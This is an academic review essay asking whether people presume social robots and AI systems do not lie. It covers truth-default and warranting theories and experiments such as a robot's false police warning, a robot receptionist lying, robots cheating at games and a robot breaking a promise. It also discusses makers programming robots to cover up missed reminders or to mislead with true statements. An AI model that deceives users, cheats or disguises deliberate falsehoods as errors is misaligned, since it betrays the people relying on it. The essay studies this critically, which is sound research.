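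Levine's essay on machines (2026), in *Automated Trust*, opens with students who used references that an AI had invented, and with recent experiments on using AI to detect deception. Levine argues that most information is accurate enough, and that fact-checking is the gold standard for finding out when it isn't. But people don't consider whether information is true unless something prompts them to, which leaves them open to misinformation. In the pill case, the best method is to look in the box, but nothing prompts the woman to do so.

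The essay broadens the theory in a way that matters for robots. In 2014 the default was a presumption of honesty, and Levine counted a message as honest if it had no deceptive purpose, even if it was false. By that definition a language model's invented reference is honest, so a student who presumes honesty is right about that but wrong to presume that the reference exists. To cover this case, the default must also include a presumption of accuracy. This is plausible, since someone who never asks whether a statement is true will not ask why it might be false, but the thought-listing experiments tested it only with human speakers.

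"People do not consider veracity" is also a little too strong as a rule about checking, because people can check without anything prompting doubt. A nurse compares every tablet with a chart because the procedure requires it, and the woman who promised her daughter to look in the box has that promise as her reason.

### How much room the default leaves

People's tendency to believe statements by default is a problem for the argument about machines and lies. If fewer than 5% of listeners think about honesty unprompted when a person speaks to them, a belief that machines never lie can affect at most those listeners.

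This objection seems right for ordinary remarks. It has less force once something has raised the question of truth, because listeners then start to weigh what they know about the speaker. In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played the same AI-generated educational podcast to two groups, 60 people in all, and told them different things about its origin. Those who knew that AI had made it reported a significantly lower need to fact-check. Asking about fact-checking brings truth to mind, so the result concerns people who are already considering it. The study was small, did not involve a robot, and measured only what people said they needed to do. The listeners may also have felt less need to check because they thought AI was accurate, rather than because they thought it had no motives.

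The objection also depends on Levine being right that belief comes first. On a rival account in psychology, people who can't tell whether a statement is true make an informed guess from the context, and their tendency to believe disappears if they can answer that they are unsure. If the rival account is right, the idea that machines have no reason to lie is part of that context and could affect belief even when nothing has gone wrong.

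### Doubts about the maker and about competence

A user may think that a robot has no motive to deceive them but that the company selling it does. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports a study in which people who read about unacceptable deceptions by robots usually blamed third parties such as developers. But those readers already knew that a deception had taken place. Thinking of the company can prompt a user to check what a robot says only if the thought occurs to them while the robot is talking.

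According to Levine's theory, people become suspicious when the truth might get in the way of what a speaker wants, so the woman would probably suspect the company's motives when the robot recommends a more expensive subscription. It is harder to see what the company would gain by falsely telling her that she has taken a tablet. It might want to hide how often its reminders fail, but she would have to know something about the product to think of that.

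Doubt about competence is a bigger difficulty, because it can lead people to check a statement without suspecting a lie. People have such doubts about chatbots. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 university students how they detect a model's invented facts and why they think these occur. Among participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) who had used a chatbot to search for information, 149 did not mention trust in their comments, 19 said they trusted chatbots by default, and 31 said they distrusted them. One of those 31 explained that chatbots "were mostly wrong".

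The silence of the 149 fits a passive default, but the 31 are harder for it to explain because they seem to begin from doubt. Levine could reply that an earlier error triggered their suspicion, which has not yet worn off. That is reasonable, but his list of triggers is open-ended, so he could say the same about almost any doubt. To test the theory on robots, researchers must decide beforehand what counts as a trigger and ask people who check a robot's statements whether they suspected a lie or a mistake.

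## Warranting: how people judge whether information could have been manipulated

If the woman doubts what the robot told her, she could ask it again, telephone her neighbour or look in the pill box. Most people would sense that looking in the box is the best of these. Warranting theory, which communication researchers developed to explain how strangers judge each other online, suggests that this is because people put more weight on information when they think the person it describes could not have altered it.

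### From bodies to profiles

The idea of warranting began as a question about bodies. Stone observed in *The War of Desire and Technology* (1995) that people who meet in person or talk by telephone reveal things such as their gender and age whether they want to or not. On a computer network, they revealed such things only if they chose to and were honest about them. Looking back after twenty years, Haimson (2015) wrote in *Book Review* that people in that period were beginning to realise that online personae were as real as physical ones, which led Stone to ask what material bodies still meant.

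Warranting, in the sense derived from Stone, is the capacity to reliably connect an online persona to a person with a body. In *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues (2009) recall an early case in which a male psychiatrist posed as a woman online and deceived several women into intimate encounters.

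Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks took up the term in 2002 to study people who meet online and then plan to meet in person. They treated the connection as a matter of degree. They defined the *warranting value* of a piece of information as how far the receiver perceives it to be "immune to manipulation by the person to whom it refers". A clever forgery can therefore have high warranting value, because the value depends on the receiver's perception. The definition covers manipulation only by the person described, which makes it hard to apply when the speaker is a robot.

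An employer's web page about a woman should therefore be more credible than her own page, and a newspaper photographer's picture of her should be more credible than one she posts herself. Walther and Parks thought people know this and use it. A job seeker might send a prospective employer to the list of her achievements on her current company's site, and a man who calls himself an environmentalist might send his date a link to a picture of himself at a Sierra Club meeting.

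They also described partial warrants, which are facts that a person supplies about himself but that others can look up, such as his full name. Jennifer Gibbs, Nicole Ellison and Chih-Hui Lai later found that online daters look up such facts, for instance by typing a name into a search engine to find public records or other profiles. Few results in the warranting literature are about checking, and most concern impressions. The finding also suggests that a robot could make checking easier by adding a fact the person can check. After telling the woman "You took it at eight," for example, it could add that Tuesday's compartment is empty, so that she knows where to look.

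### Friends and counters

As evidence about a profile's owner, a friend's remark on the profile has advantages over what the owner writes there. The owner didn't write the remark and can't reword it, and the friend belongs to a circle of people who know the owner and could contradict a false remark.

Figures that software generates, such as the number of friends on a profile or a review score on an auction site, have a similar advantage, because the user can't simply type in a larger number. Earle describes auction studies in which a seller's own photograph of an item had more warranting value than a stock image and led to more sales. A good review score added to the effect. Earle also describes a study in which people gave more weight to a LinkedIn recommendation from someone's former supervisor than to one from a former subordinate, perhaps because it is easier to pressure a subordinate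 into giving praise.

### The Facebook test

Walther and colleagues tested the principle with mock Facebook profiles of a student named Chris Smith. Participants believed that Chris was also in the laboratory and would soon talk to them. In the first experiment, 115 students saw profiles in which Chris claimed to be outgoing or shy and friends' posts suggested one or the other. In the second, 125 students saw claims and posts about Chris's looks, with a photograph that earlier participants had rated as neutral. The table gives the average ratings on five-point scales.

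| Chris's own claims | Friends' posts | Rated outgoingness | Rated attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 4.27 | 3.30 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 3.99 | 3.16 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 2.98 | 3.47 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 2.22 | 3.22 |

Averaged over the conditions, changing what Chris's friends wrote moved the rating of how outgoing Chris seemed by about 0.5 points, while changing what Chris wrote moved it by about 1.5. Walther and colleagues call the support for warranting here "tenuous". They suggest that friends may not know a person's temperament better than the person does, and that participants may have seen little reason for Chris to lie about being outgoing.

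Friends' posts influenced ratings of the profile owner's looks more than the owner's own posts did. But they moved the rating by only 0.2 points, and the result was barely significant (p = .047) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would not have reached the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. Walther and colleagues write that the second experiment "definitively supported" warranting, which seems too strong for an effect of that size.

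Participants also rated Chris's honesty, and these differences were larger. The honesty ratings were 2.87 and 2.98 when Chris claimed to be attractive, depending on whether the friends agreed, and 3.60 and 3.40 when Chris claimed to be unattractive. Whether the friends agreed made no significant difference. People apparently distrusted a claim that flattered the speaker, even if nobody contradicted it.

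### Control and self-interest

Later work separated whether someone could have manipulated the information from whether they had a reason to, which the Facebook test had mixed together. David DeAndrea concentrated first on control. His *Advancing Warranting Theory* (2014) set out testable propositions about warranting value, and he and C. J. Carpenter developed questionnaires for control in *Measuring the Construct of Warranting Value and Testing Warranting Theory* (2018). Besides a general scale, the questionnaires measure three forms of control. *Modification control* is the power to change what other people have said about you, *dissemination control* is the power to choose what gets shown, and *source obfuscation* is hiding who is really speaking. A restaurant owner who deletes bad reviews exercises dissemination control, and one who writes a glowing review under a customer's name obfuscates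 the source.

People seem to take such control into account. DeAndrea and colleagues found in 2018 that readers give less weight to favourable reviews on a business's own website than to the same reviews by the same people on a site the business doesn't control.

A later study by DeAndrea and Vendemia (2019), *The Influence of Self-Generated and Third-Party Claims Online*, examined motive. They showed people a news article about a new restaurant. It quoted either the restaurant's owner or the owner of a nearby business, who said the restaurant had either exceeded expectations in its first month or struggled. They analysed answers from 129 students in one experiment and 226 older and more varied adults in a second.

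The adults in the second experiment gave the neighbour's quotes higher warranting value than the owner's (5.21 against 2.92 on a seven-point scale), whether the news was good or bad. Warranting value alone would have led them to find the neighbour more accurate in both cases. But they thought the neighbour gained more than the owner from bad news about the restaurant (5.38 against 3.68), and the owner gained more from good news (6.07 against 3.67). The more a speaker seemed to gain, the less accurate people judged the quote. For bad news, this favoured the owner's own admission. The effect was moderate among the students, at about 0.7 points out of seven, and only 0.2 to 0.3 points in the second experiment.

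The owner had full control over what he told the reporter about his own restaurant, but participants held this against him less when he seemed to gain nothing by it. Users may treat a robot the same way if they think it has nothing to gain. This is the closest warranting research comes to supporting the premise that the no-lie assumption removes a reason for doubt. However, the speakers were people, and the participants only rated what they read and had no way to check it.

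### Earle's comparison of the two theories

Earle tried to vary control and motive separately, and to test whether warranting theory or truth-default theory better explains how people respond to them. In the first experiment, 215 students looked at the profile of "Alex" on an invented dating site for their university. Some read that members wrote their own profiles, and others read that the university generated them from its records. Some also read that the best profile each month would win a $20 coffee voucher. The second experiment, with 300 American adults aged 18 to 32, used a site open to everyone. Here, profiles were described as written either by members or by an AI that drew on social media and other public data, and the prize was a $1,000 clothing voucher and a year of free meals.

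Based on warranting theory, Earle predicted that the profile would have more warranting value if Alex had less control over it or less motive to manipulate it. The content would then seem truer, which would make Alex seem more trustworthy and, in turn, warmer. The sequence based on truth-default theory also started with warranting value, because a low value might trigger suspicion, but the effect on trustworthiness came next, followed by warmth and then how true the content seemed.

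The first link held for control. Participants who thought Alex had more control gave the profile less warranting value, with a correlation of −.47 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second. Earle adapted both measures from DeAndrea and Carpenter's scales, so similar wording may account for some of these correlations. Participants who saw more motive also gave the profile less warranting value, though this correlation was weaker. Those who found the content truer also found Alex more trustworthy and warmer, as Earle had predicted.

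In both experiments, warranting value had almost no correlation with how true the content seemed or how trustworthy Alex seemed. Both chains ran through warranting value, so both failed at that step. Earle afterwards reran the analysis using participants' own ratings of Alex's control instead of their assigned condition. Both chains then fitted the data from the second experiment, which gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

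The experiments didn't really test motive, because the prizes did little to raise people's ratings of it. In the second experiment, people rated Alex's motive at 5.77 out of seven with the prize and 5.65 without it. Earle argues that everyone on a dating site already has a reason to look good, so a voucher adds little. Earle also wonders whether online daters start from a "lie default" and expect every profile to be at least slightly false. If so, a dating site was an awkward place to test a theory that people don't think of deception until something prompts them.

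The AI-written profile is the closest these experiments come to testing a machine as the source. It scored much higher on warranting value than the profile Alex supposedly wrote (4.74 against 2.91). But in that experiment, participants who thought Alex had *more* control over the profile also tended to find its content truer (r = .21), the opposite of what the warranting principle would suggest. Participants may have trusted the AI not to flatter Alex but doubted that it would describe Alex accurately. If so, giving Alex less control over the profile would have made a lie less likely but an honest mistake more likely. Earle did not measure this, but the same trade-off could arise with a care robot.

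### Extending the theory to robots

Nobody appears to have tested warranting theory directly on social robots. DeAndrea and Vendemia leave open how people judge the warranting value of information from algorithms and other non-human sources, and whether it makes sense to consider the machine's motives or its programmers'. Applying the theory to robots therefore extends it, and the answers to both questions probably depend on what the robot is talking about.

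**Other people and the world.** Suppose the robot tells the woman's daughter, "The carer came at nine this morning." The carer was due at eight and would like the daughter to believe he was on time. He can't edit the robot's log, so the robot's statement has the same advantage over his own as a friend's post about someone has over that person's profile. The robot looks like an independent source to the daughter, and it is independent of the carer. But its maker decides what it records and how it reports it. If the care agency rents the robot and can correct its log, the carer's employer controls the evidence about when he arrived.

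"You took it at eight" is about the woman, so it seems to belong here too, but it also implies that the robot's reminder worked. A maker that wants its reminders to look reliable has a reason to want the robot to say this, although the woman may hear only a remark about her morning.

"I don't record what you say" is a robot's equivalent of a self-description, which should have the least warranting value. Users may instead take it as a readout, like the charge level on a phone, and trust it as much as they would a figure that software generates. That could be a mistake. On Facebook, Chris can't enter a false number of friends because Facebook, not Chris, counts them. But if a robot says "I have given you 340 reminders on time", the company that programmed the count also provides the service that the count makes look good.

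When a robot promotes its maker's products, for example by saying "The premium plan will call for help if you fall", the nearest parallel is a favourable review on a business's own website. Readers discount such reviews when they notice whose site they are on. A website usually shows the company's name at the top, but a robot has its own name and voice and may have been in the house for a year, which can make the maker easy to overlook. The maker can therefore benefit from source obfuscation without hiding anything. If the robot adds that nine out of ten customers recommend the plan, the maker has also chosen which customers to count.

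In all of these cases, the robot's maker or operator controls the content. A language model reduces that control, but the maker still chooses the model, its instructions and the records it can access.

The original definition of warranting value misses much of this because it covers only manipulation by the person described. Researchers have since widened it to include control over any information that benefits that person or business, which helps with the premium plan example. For robots, it would be better to ask who could have altered the statement and whether any of them gains from it. The daughter can then trust the robot's log over the carer's word and still want to know whether the agency can edit the log.

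Researchers could adapt DeAndrea and Vendemia's restaurant experiment to test whether users make these distinctions. A robot could give the quote, and the researchers could tell some participants that the restaurant had supplied the robot's words and others that the neighbouring business had. To measure checking, they would also have to give participants another source, such as a page of sales figures, and record who opens it.

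### The same sentence in a shop

Suppose a shopper looking for a cordless vacuum cleaner gets the same statement, "The battery lasts an hour", from three sources. She hears it from a salesperson who earns commission and from a robot that guides customers around the shop and plays text supplied by the manufacturer. She reads it in a report by a consumer organisation that bought the cleaner anonymously and timed the battery. The table ranks the sources from 1, the hardest for the manufacturer to manipulate, to 3, the easiest.

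| Source | Rank as the shopper might see it | Actual rank | Why the actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | 1 | 1 | The manufacturer had no hand in the test or the text |
| Salesperson | 3 | 2 | The commission is a motive to exaggerate, but the manufacturer doesn't choose the words |
| Shop robot | 2 | 3 | The manufacturer wrote the sentence |

The shopper trusts the salesperson least because the salesperson has an obvious motive to sell. The robot earns no commission, and the shopper may also think machines are more accurate than people. But the salesperson may have used the cleaner or dealt with customers who returned it, and can correct the manufacturer's figure ("more like forty minutes, to be honest"), while the robot can only repeat the manufacturer's text.

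The actual ranks depend on who supplies and controls the information, which the shopper cannot tell by looking at the robot. If the consumer organisation supplied the robot's figures directly and neither the shop nor the manufacturer could change them, the robot would be nearly as good a source as the organisation's report. If the salesperson is reading from the manufacturer's card, the salesperson is about as good a source as the card.

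The sentence can still be true despite its low rank. The battery may well last an hour on the lowest setting and fifteen minutes on the setting that cleans a carpet. In that case the manufacturer has paltered, meaning it has misled people with a true statement, and the salesperson and the robot have repeated that statement. A good test report would state which setting was used.

The shopper's ranking matters most if she decides to be careful. Suppose she distrusts the salesperson and asks the robot how long the battery lasts. It says an hour, and she buys the cleaner, satisfied that she has a second opinion. But if the salesperson got the figure from the manufacturer's brochure, both answers came from the manufacturer.

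## Whether people think that robots can lie

A shopper who believes a robot over a salesperson may think only that the robot earns no commission. The first premise of the argument about machines and lies is stronger, because it holds that users assume machines do not lie at all. Experiments seem to give conflicting results on this, and much of the conflict comes from differences in how much researchers told participants about what the robot knew and why it spoke.

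### A false warning about police

*Lying About Lying* (Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, 2023) provides the most direct support for the premise. It describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which 341 people online and another 20 in a laboratory drove a friend to hospital in a simulated emergency. As they set off, a robotic assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit. On arrival they learned that there had been no police and asked the robot why it had given them false information.

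The robot gave one of five replies. In three of them, it admitted the deception and apologised. One of these included nothing more, one added an emotional plea for forgiveness, and one explained that the robot had expected the driver to be reckless. The fourth reply was just "I am sorry", and the fifth contained neither an apology nor an admission. None of the replies fully restored the drivers' trust, but the plain apology restored more than the others. Among the replies that admitted the deception, the one with the explanation restored the most.

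Rogers, Webber and Howard think the plain apology worked because people assume that false information from a robot is a system error, and "I am sorry" doesn't challenge that assumption. If they are right, a woman who finds her pill still in its compartment and hears her robot apologise will conclude that the robot is faulty, even if its maker programmed it to cover up missed reminders.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Drivers who heard one of the three admissions learned that the robot had deceived them, while those who heard the plain apology learned nothing about why the warning was false. So the comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that people trust a robot less once it has admitted to deceiving them, but it doesn't show what the drivers who heard only "I am sorry" believed. Some may have blamed a sensor. Others may have suspected a trick and forgiven it because it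 was for their own safety, or may not have thought about the cause at all. It would have been more informative to ask the drivers at the hospital, before the robot replied, why they thought the warning was false.

The experiment also lacked a human passenger who gave the same false warning, and people too can gain by not revealing their intentions. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, describe an experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues in which participants played hiring managers and watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes wrongly. When the alleged cause was ignorance of the tax code, participants placed more trust in accountants who apologised than in those who denied the accusation. When the alleged error was deliberate, denial worked better. A robot's bare apology might therefore work for the same reason a person's would,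 because it sounds like an apology for a mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a similar finding that robots' apologies can help if people attribute the error to a lack of competence, although research on repairing trust in robots has had mixed results overall.

In the laboratory, 45% of the drivers kept to the speed limit, and a common reason they gave was that the robot knew more about the situation than they did. That figure measures how many drivers obeyed the robot, not how many checked what it told them. A driver could also believe that the robot knew more without having any opinion on whether robots lie.

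The presumption that a robot's false statement is an error may become less accurate in future. Rogers (2024) argues in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* that people often lie successfully to help themselves or others, so a robot that learns social skills from people may learn to lie too.

### A receptionist called Ken

People seem to readily accept that a robot they read about has lied. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Half read that Ken was an experienced employee, and the rest that Ken was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. Ken knows the manager, Mary, does paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says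 she is not in the hotel.

When Mary was in her office, 92% of readers said Ken had lied, whether Ken was a robot or a human. In another version, Mary had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so Ken's statement was true by accident. In that case, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

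The one clear difference was that, when the statement was accidentally true, fewer readers said the robot had intended to deceive the guest (about 78%, against 97% for the human, working back from Kneer's regression). But most of that gap comes from an unusually high figure for the human, which was only about 83% when the statement was false. It is hard to see why a human's intention should be more obvious when Mary happens to be out shopping, so this is only weak evidence that people hold robots to a different standard.

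Kneer cites related experiments that make it less likely that readers were only speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a printer hates them. Participants could choose to say that a machine had "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of knowledge proper, and most declined. These experiments were about knowledge, however, not lying. What people ascribe to machines also varies with the context. In another experiment he cites, people were willing to call a machine's painting art but not to say that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

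A more serious limitation is how much the story reveals about Ken's beliefs and motives. Readers are told outright that Ken thinks Mary is in her office, which is the fact that matters most when English speakers decide whether a statement is a lie. They aren't told that Ken wants to mislead the guest, but they have just read that Mary doesn't want to be disturbed, so they can easily work out why Ken says what it does.

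A guest at a real desk would know neither of these things. If the robot told him the manager was out and he then saw her leave her office, he would have to decide whether the robot had lied, had failed to register her return, or was reading from an old timetable. When the speaker is a machine, it is natural to guess that something has gone wrong with it.

Both results can therefore be right. People's idea of lying extends to robots, and they apply it readily when they know what the robot "thought". When they have to infer this, they may assume the robot is faulty before they consider that it lied. The premise is wrong if it means that people believe machines cannot lie, but lying may still not be the explanation that comes to mind when a machine is wrong.

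These findings are only indirect evidence of what people assume when they first hear a falsehood. Kneer's readers knew that Ken's statement contradicted what Ken thought before they judged it, and the drivers learned that there were no police before they heard the robot's reply. The argument depends on what the woman assumes about her robot at ten in the morning, when she has no sign that anything is wrong.

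### What people infer from a robot that cheats

Games come closer to ordinary use, since players have to work out how to interpret the robot's behavior. In *No fair!!*, Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly or cheated, by announcing the wrong winner or by changing its hand after seeing the player's. According to a summary in Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, players found both kinds of cheating less fair and honest than normal play, and tended to attribute more of a mind to the cheating robot. But they tended to see the changed hand as deliberate and the wrong announcement as a malfunction.

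The wrong announcement is more relevant here than the changed hand because it is a false statement. But it had no chance of deceiving the player, who could see both hands, and a person who made it might also seem confused. The changed hand is harder to attribute to a fault, because the robot has to register what the player chose and then switch to the one gesture that beats it. So the contrast may depend less on whether the robot used words or gestures than on how easily a fault could explain its behaviour. A fault could also easily explain a false "You took it at eight".

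Cheating seems to affect people differently from other bad behaviour. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Yasuda and colleagues, the robot cheated, cursed or insulted the player, and people talked to it more only when it cheated.

Neither game had a human cheater, so these results don't show that people treat robots differently from other people. Ullman and colleagues included one in their videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they can't see. They showed the videos to online participants and kept 179 of them for the analysis. In the dishonest version, one player, either a NAO robot or a man, moved their ship out of the line of fire and then called the shot a miss. Viewers had to infer the player's intention from the video.

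On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the cheating man's intentionality at 5.81 and the cheating robot's at 5.29. Cheating raised the rating by about 0.8 points for the man and 0.4 for the robot, but the difference between these increases was only marginally significant (p = .09). Viewers also rated the cheating robot as slightly more trustworthy than the cheating man (2.36 against 1.88). Ullman and colleagues suggest that people held the robot less accountable.

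That is possible, but viewers had found the robot more trustworthy when it played honestly as well. The intentionality rating is also hard to interpret because participants saw only the word "intentionality" and, as Ullman and colleagues acknowledge, may have understood it in different ways. The safest reading is that people who have to infer a motive still see plenty of one in a robot, though perhaps slightly less than in a person.

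### A robot that breaks a promise

In the experiment by Sebo and colleagues, the robot gave people much more information to judge it by. In the study, 82 people, mostly students, played a shooting game on tablets against a NAO robot called Echo. Before the third of ten rounds, Echo promised not to use a special move that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but it used the move during that round. With half of the players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with the other half it celebrated ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

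Players afterwards rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. The average was 5.56 out of seven, so it seems unlikely that people generally assume machines don't lie. Even players who heard Echo blame the wrong button and apologise averaged 5.05.

However, some players may have used "lied" to mean only that Echo had broken its promise. Someone who promises not to press a button and then presses it by accident has broken a promise without lying. Sebo and colleagues attribute the high ratings to the broken promise. The players may also have disbelieved the excuse.

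Players' next actions are better evidence of whether they saw a motive. In the fourth round, they could use a special move either to collect points or to freeze Echo. Collecting usually helped their score more, so freezing Echo was mostly a way to annoy it or get even. Of those who had seen Echo celebrate, 45% froze it, compared with 21% of those who had heard it blame the wrong button. One player said they did it "to get Echo back for lying to me". The difference between the groups had disappeared by the next opportunity, two rounds later.

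When Echo celebrated and later apologised, players rated it 6.50 for lying. When it celebrated and later denied pressing the button, they rated it only 5.05, although the denial was a second falsehood and contradicted what Echo had said a minute before. The apology contained an admission ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did"), which players seem to have considered when judging whether Echo had lied. Similarly, participants in the driving experiment who heard their robot admit to deception had its own statement that the false warning was not an error.

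Even so, 60% of the players who heard Echo celebrate and then deny having done so froze the robot at the first opportunity, the highest share of any group. These players were more willing to punish the robot than to call it a liar, so a questionnaire about lying can miss some of people's objections to a machine.

Echo said aloud what it was doing and, like the robots in the other games, had something to win. The experiment shows that people can take offence at a robot's apparent bad faith when it is this obvious, but it is weak evidence about whether they would suspect bad faith in a quiet, helpful machine.

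### Errors and choices

Rogers, Webber and Howard's explanation of their result implies that it matters whether people think a robot's failure was an accident. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues tested this in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. In a computer game, 44 students carried out two scouting missions behind a guide who could detect explosives. The guide was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a virtual four-legged robot for the others. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide later said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

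The students rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity on five-point scales. These are the averages for both kinds of guide together.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
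| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students' belief in the guide's good intentions recovered almost completely when they heard that the explosion was due to an error, but fell even further when they heard that it was due to a choice. This was true for both the soldier and the robot.

This weakens the case for treating the Georgia Tech result as specific to machines. If people forgive errors more easily than choices in both humans and robots, an apology that seems to be for an error should help either one. But Kox and colleagues told the students what had caused the explosion, so the students did not have to guess. People might react the same way to a choice admitted by a human or a robot, yet still be quicker to guess that a robot made an error than that a human did when neither gives the cause.

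The finding of no difference between the guides is also less reliable than it looks, because each group had only 22 students, too few to rule out a modest difference, and both guides were characters on a screen. Earlier studies that Kox and colleagues cite did find differences. In one, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but judged the human more harshly for a lack of benevolence or integrity. This is roughly what one would expect if people look for motives when a human fails them and for faults when a machine does.

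Some students saw the robot guide as separate from its equipment. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect", which puts the blame on the sensors. Someone who thinks this way about a care robot could find an error in its log, blame the log, and still trust everything else the robot says.

### "It was only programmed"

Some people say, unprompted, that a robot can't deceive. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants each read one of three stories and wrote how they would justify what the robot had done. The researchers counted the answers that mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive.

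| What the robot did in the story | Answers mentioning programming or inability to deceive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | 14 of 169 | 8.3% |
| Secretly filmed a guest in a holiday home | 25 of 161 | 15.5% |
| Complained of soreness while helping a colleague to move a couch | 46 of 166 | 27.7% |

(For the second story, the published article gives 19%, which doesn't match its own count.)

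These figures don't show what share of people assume that robots can't lie. The category combines "it can't deceive anyone", which rules out a lie, with "it was programmed to do that", which is compatible with a lie by the programmer. The question also asked for a justification, not for an opinion about what robots can do. Participants who read about the widow had a good excuse to offer, that the robot had spared her feelings, so they had less reason to mention its programming. Many of them may have believed that robots can't lie but not said so.

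The answers are more informative about how people respond to the idea that a robot is programmed. It could lead them to ask who wrote the program and why, but often it didn't. Among participants who mentioned programming when responding to the story about the couch, 62% did not think anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. For the story about the widow, the figure was 43%, or only about six people.

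## Whether a robot's statements are believed more than a person's

People who accept that a robot could lie may still believe it more readily than a person, simply because they think machines get things right. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described this rule of thumb in 2008 and called it the *machine heuristic*. His evidence came from online news. He and Clifford Nass had shown people identical stories and varied who had supposedly picked them. Participants rated the stories as better when they thought the computer had picked them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar's explanation was that people assume a computer has no ideology to push. (They rated the stories best of all when they thought other readers had picked them.)

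Researchers measure the heuristic by asking people how far they agree with statements about machines. Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *Humanoid Robots*, used items such as "If a machine does a job, then the work was error-free." Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, asked whether a particular source was free of errors and had machine-like precision, accuracy and objectivity. The wording still differs between studies, although *Machine heuristic* (2024) offers a standard seven-item scale, developed in three surveys with a total of 1,129 people. The same surveys yielded six sets of labels for machines, some flattering (expert, efficient, fair) and others unflattering (rigid, superfluous).

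The unflattering labels resemble what researchers call the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines lack judgement. Lan and colleagues measured it by asking whether a source was mechanistic, lacked intuition, and could detect emotion or understand context. One person can hold both positive and negative beliefs about machines and apply them to different questions. The woman with the care robot might trust its record of when her reminder went off, but not its judgement of whether her daughter sounded worried on the telephone. People also differ in which belief they hold more strongly. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a paper on software that moderates online content, found that users who distrust other people tend to be more positive about machines.

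### Accuracy, impartiality and honesty

The machine heuristic covers accuracy and impartiality, which are both different from honesty. Someone who believes machines are accurate puts *e*, the chance of a mistake, lower for a robot, whereas the no-lie assumption affects only *l*, the chance of a lie. Someone who believes robots are impartial also puts *e* lower, because a biased speaker can be wrong without lying. For example, a carer who is convinced that the woman always forgets her tablets might glance at the box, see what he expects to see, and sincerely report that she missed one.

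A user can accept the machine heuristic without making the no-lie assumption. For example, she may think that her robot's records are perfect but that its maker would be willing to mislead her.

The heuristic comes closest to the no-lie assumption in an experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent, either human or machine, which then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among people who believed in the heuristic, and people who didn't believe in it treated the two agents alike. The suggested reason is that believers think machines don't gossip or want to take anyone's money, which is a belief about motives. Sundar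 added that the people who run the machine may well want to take it.

However, Sundar and Kim measured whether people would give an agent information, not whether they believed what it told them. Someone can feel safe typing a card number into a machine and still doubt that it has found the cheapest flight.

### A person, a robot and a smart speaker

Finkel and Krämer compared robots with people directly. They had 338 German speakers, most of them students, watch a one-minute video about a 2019 reform of state payments to students. The presenter was a person (one of three, all in their twenties), a robot (NAO or Pepper) or a smart speaker (Amazon's Echo Show or Google's Nest Mini). The information was correct in half of the conditions, and in the others the presenter falsely announced that the government was about to reverse the reform and cut the payments. Viewers rated the presenter's competence,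 trustworthiness and goodwill, which communication researchers treat as the components of source credibility, on seven-point scales.

Viewers rated the humans as more trustworthy and better-intentioned than the robots or the smart speakers. They also rated the humans as slightly more competent than the robots, by 0.36 points, but not significantly more competent than the smart speakers. Finkel and Krämer had predicted that the smart speakers would come out ahead when the information was correct and behind when it was false, but the results supported neither prediction. The second prediction came from research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a program make a mistake prefer a human's advice, even if the human also makes mistakes.

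More surprisingly, the truth of the speech made no significant difference to how viewers rated any of the speakers. In a pre-test, 47 other people had rated the true text about 44 points more credible than the false one on a scale from 1 to 101. So people could notice the falsehood, at least when asked about the text itself. Finkel and Krämer suggest that viewers ignored it when rating the speaker because it had no consequences. If so, the experiment may be a poor guide to how people rate a robot whose false statement has just made them miss a dose of medicine.

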